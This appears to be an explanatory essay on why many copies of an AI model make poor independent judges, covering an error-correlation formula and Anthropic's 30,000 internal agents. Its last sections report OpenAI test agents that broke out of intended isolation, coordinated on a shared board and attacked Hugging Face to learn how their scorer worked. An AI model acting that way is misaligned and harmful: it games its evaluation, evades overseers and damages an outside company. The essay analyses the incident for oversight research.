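Suppose *n* copies each estimate a number, and the error of each estimate has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors are spread. The correlation ρ between any two copies' errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average estimate is:

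σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. Suppose the copies are estimating the size of a crowd in a square from a photograph. Each may misjudge in its own way how close together people are standing, and those errors mostly cancel out. But if every copy uses the same wrong figure for the area of the square, the average will be wrong however many copies there are.

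With a correlation of 0.3 and a thousand copies, the variance is 0.3007σ². About 3.3 independent judges (1/0.3007) would be as accurate. The next table gives this equivalent number for other cases.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

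Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces a thousand copies to about 20 independent judges.

Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models, even those from different companies, made especially similar errors.

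That 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't replace ρ in the formula. Kim and colleagues scored how similar the agents' outputs were within each team and got averages of 0.41 to 0.50. Those scores can't replace ρ either, because two agents can write similar text and both be right. But copies of one model have the same weights and learned from the same data, so their errors should usually be at least as closely related as those of different models.

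Using different models in one team may make their errors less similar, but it also brings in weaker members, and it hasn't worked reliably. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Giving copies different evidence may be more useful, as Anthropic does by having its subagents read different web pages.

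Copies can be worth much more when something can check their answers, because one correct answer among a thousand is then enough. Correlation still matters, though. Suppose a model solves hard mathematics problems in 1% of its attempts. If every attempt at every problem has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts solves a given problem is:

1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%

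Suppose instead that the model always solves the same 1% of problems and never solves the others. Its success rate on a single attempt is still 1%, but a thousand attempts at every problem will solve no more than that. Testing a model once on each problem can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show how much copying would help.

Sotala proposed that a digital mind could create thousands of copies of itself, each modified differently, test them for a long time and keep only the ones that improved. The copies would not all have the same opinions, but the method depends on tests that reveal harmful changes.

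### Thirty thousand agents in one company

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published that month, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. In July, it had concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration and was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

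This is good evidence that 30,000 agents do not amount to 30,000 extra researchers. But the agents could still add a lot without doubling the rate of progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 40% of a company's work instantly and had no effect on the rest, progress would be 1.67 times as fast, which would be a very large gain for a research company.

Anthropic's finding is also a judgement about its own work, and a hard one to make because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed in the same months without its agents. Some of the agents may also have duplicated each other's work or waited for people to review it.

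### How a shared aim spread among agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with agents that it had meant to keep isolated. Many of the agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked together. METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

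OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly 60 each. About 700 joined the attack.

Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so these agents had a common interest in getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

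The agents organised themselves quickly. Within a few hours, more than 50 had found the board and exchanged over a thousand messages. At first they mostly asked each other for help, but later they mostly shared information and ideas. One agent became a coordinator, complained about duplicated effort and sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents divided these assignments further. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also agreed on signals for claiming a job, objecting to a plan or calling a halt.

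METR reports that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. These agents behaved somewhat like Bostrom's "copy clan", although nobody had given them a common goal.

OpenAI was running the agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that it used only internally. So the agents did not need identical weights, or any channel more direct than written messages, to adopt the same aim. Being stuck on the same kind of problem seems to have been enough for many of them, once they could exchange messages.

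Not every agent adopted the aim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that called another's actions malicious and decided not to take part. Its refusal did not prevent the attack. A developer that relies on agents to supervise each other needs some of them to object when the others go wrong. Agents with similar judgement are less likely to do so, and for the same reason a thousand copies make a poor panel of independent judges.

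METR's evidence does not show how often agents would join such a project, because its analysis covers only agents that used the board, not those that saw the messages and stayed away. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication, and a commenter on LessWrong criticised the company for setting such restrictive terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.
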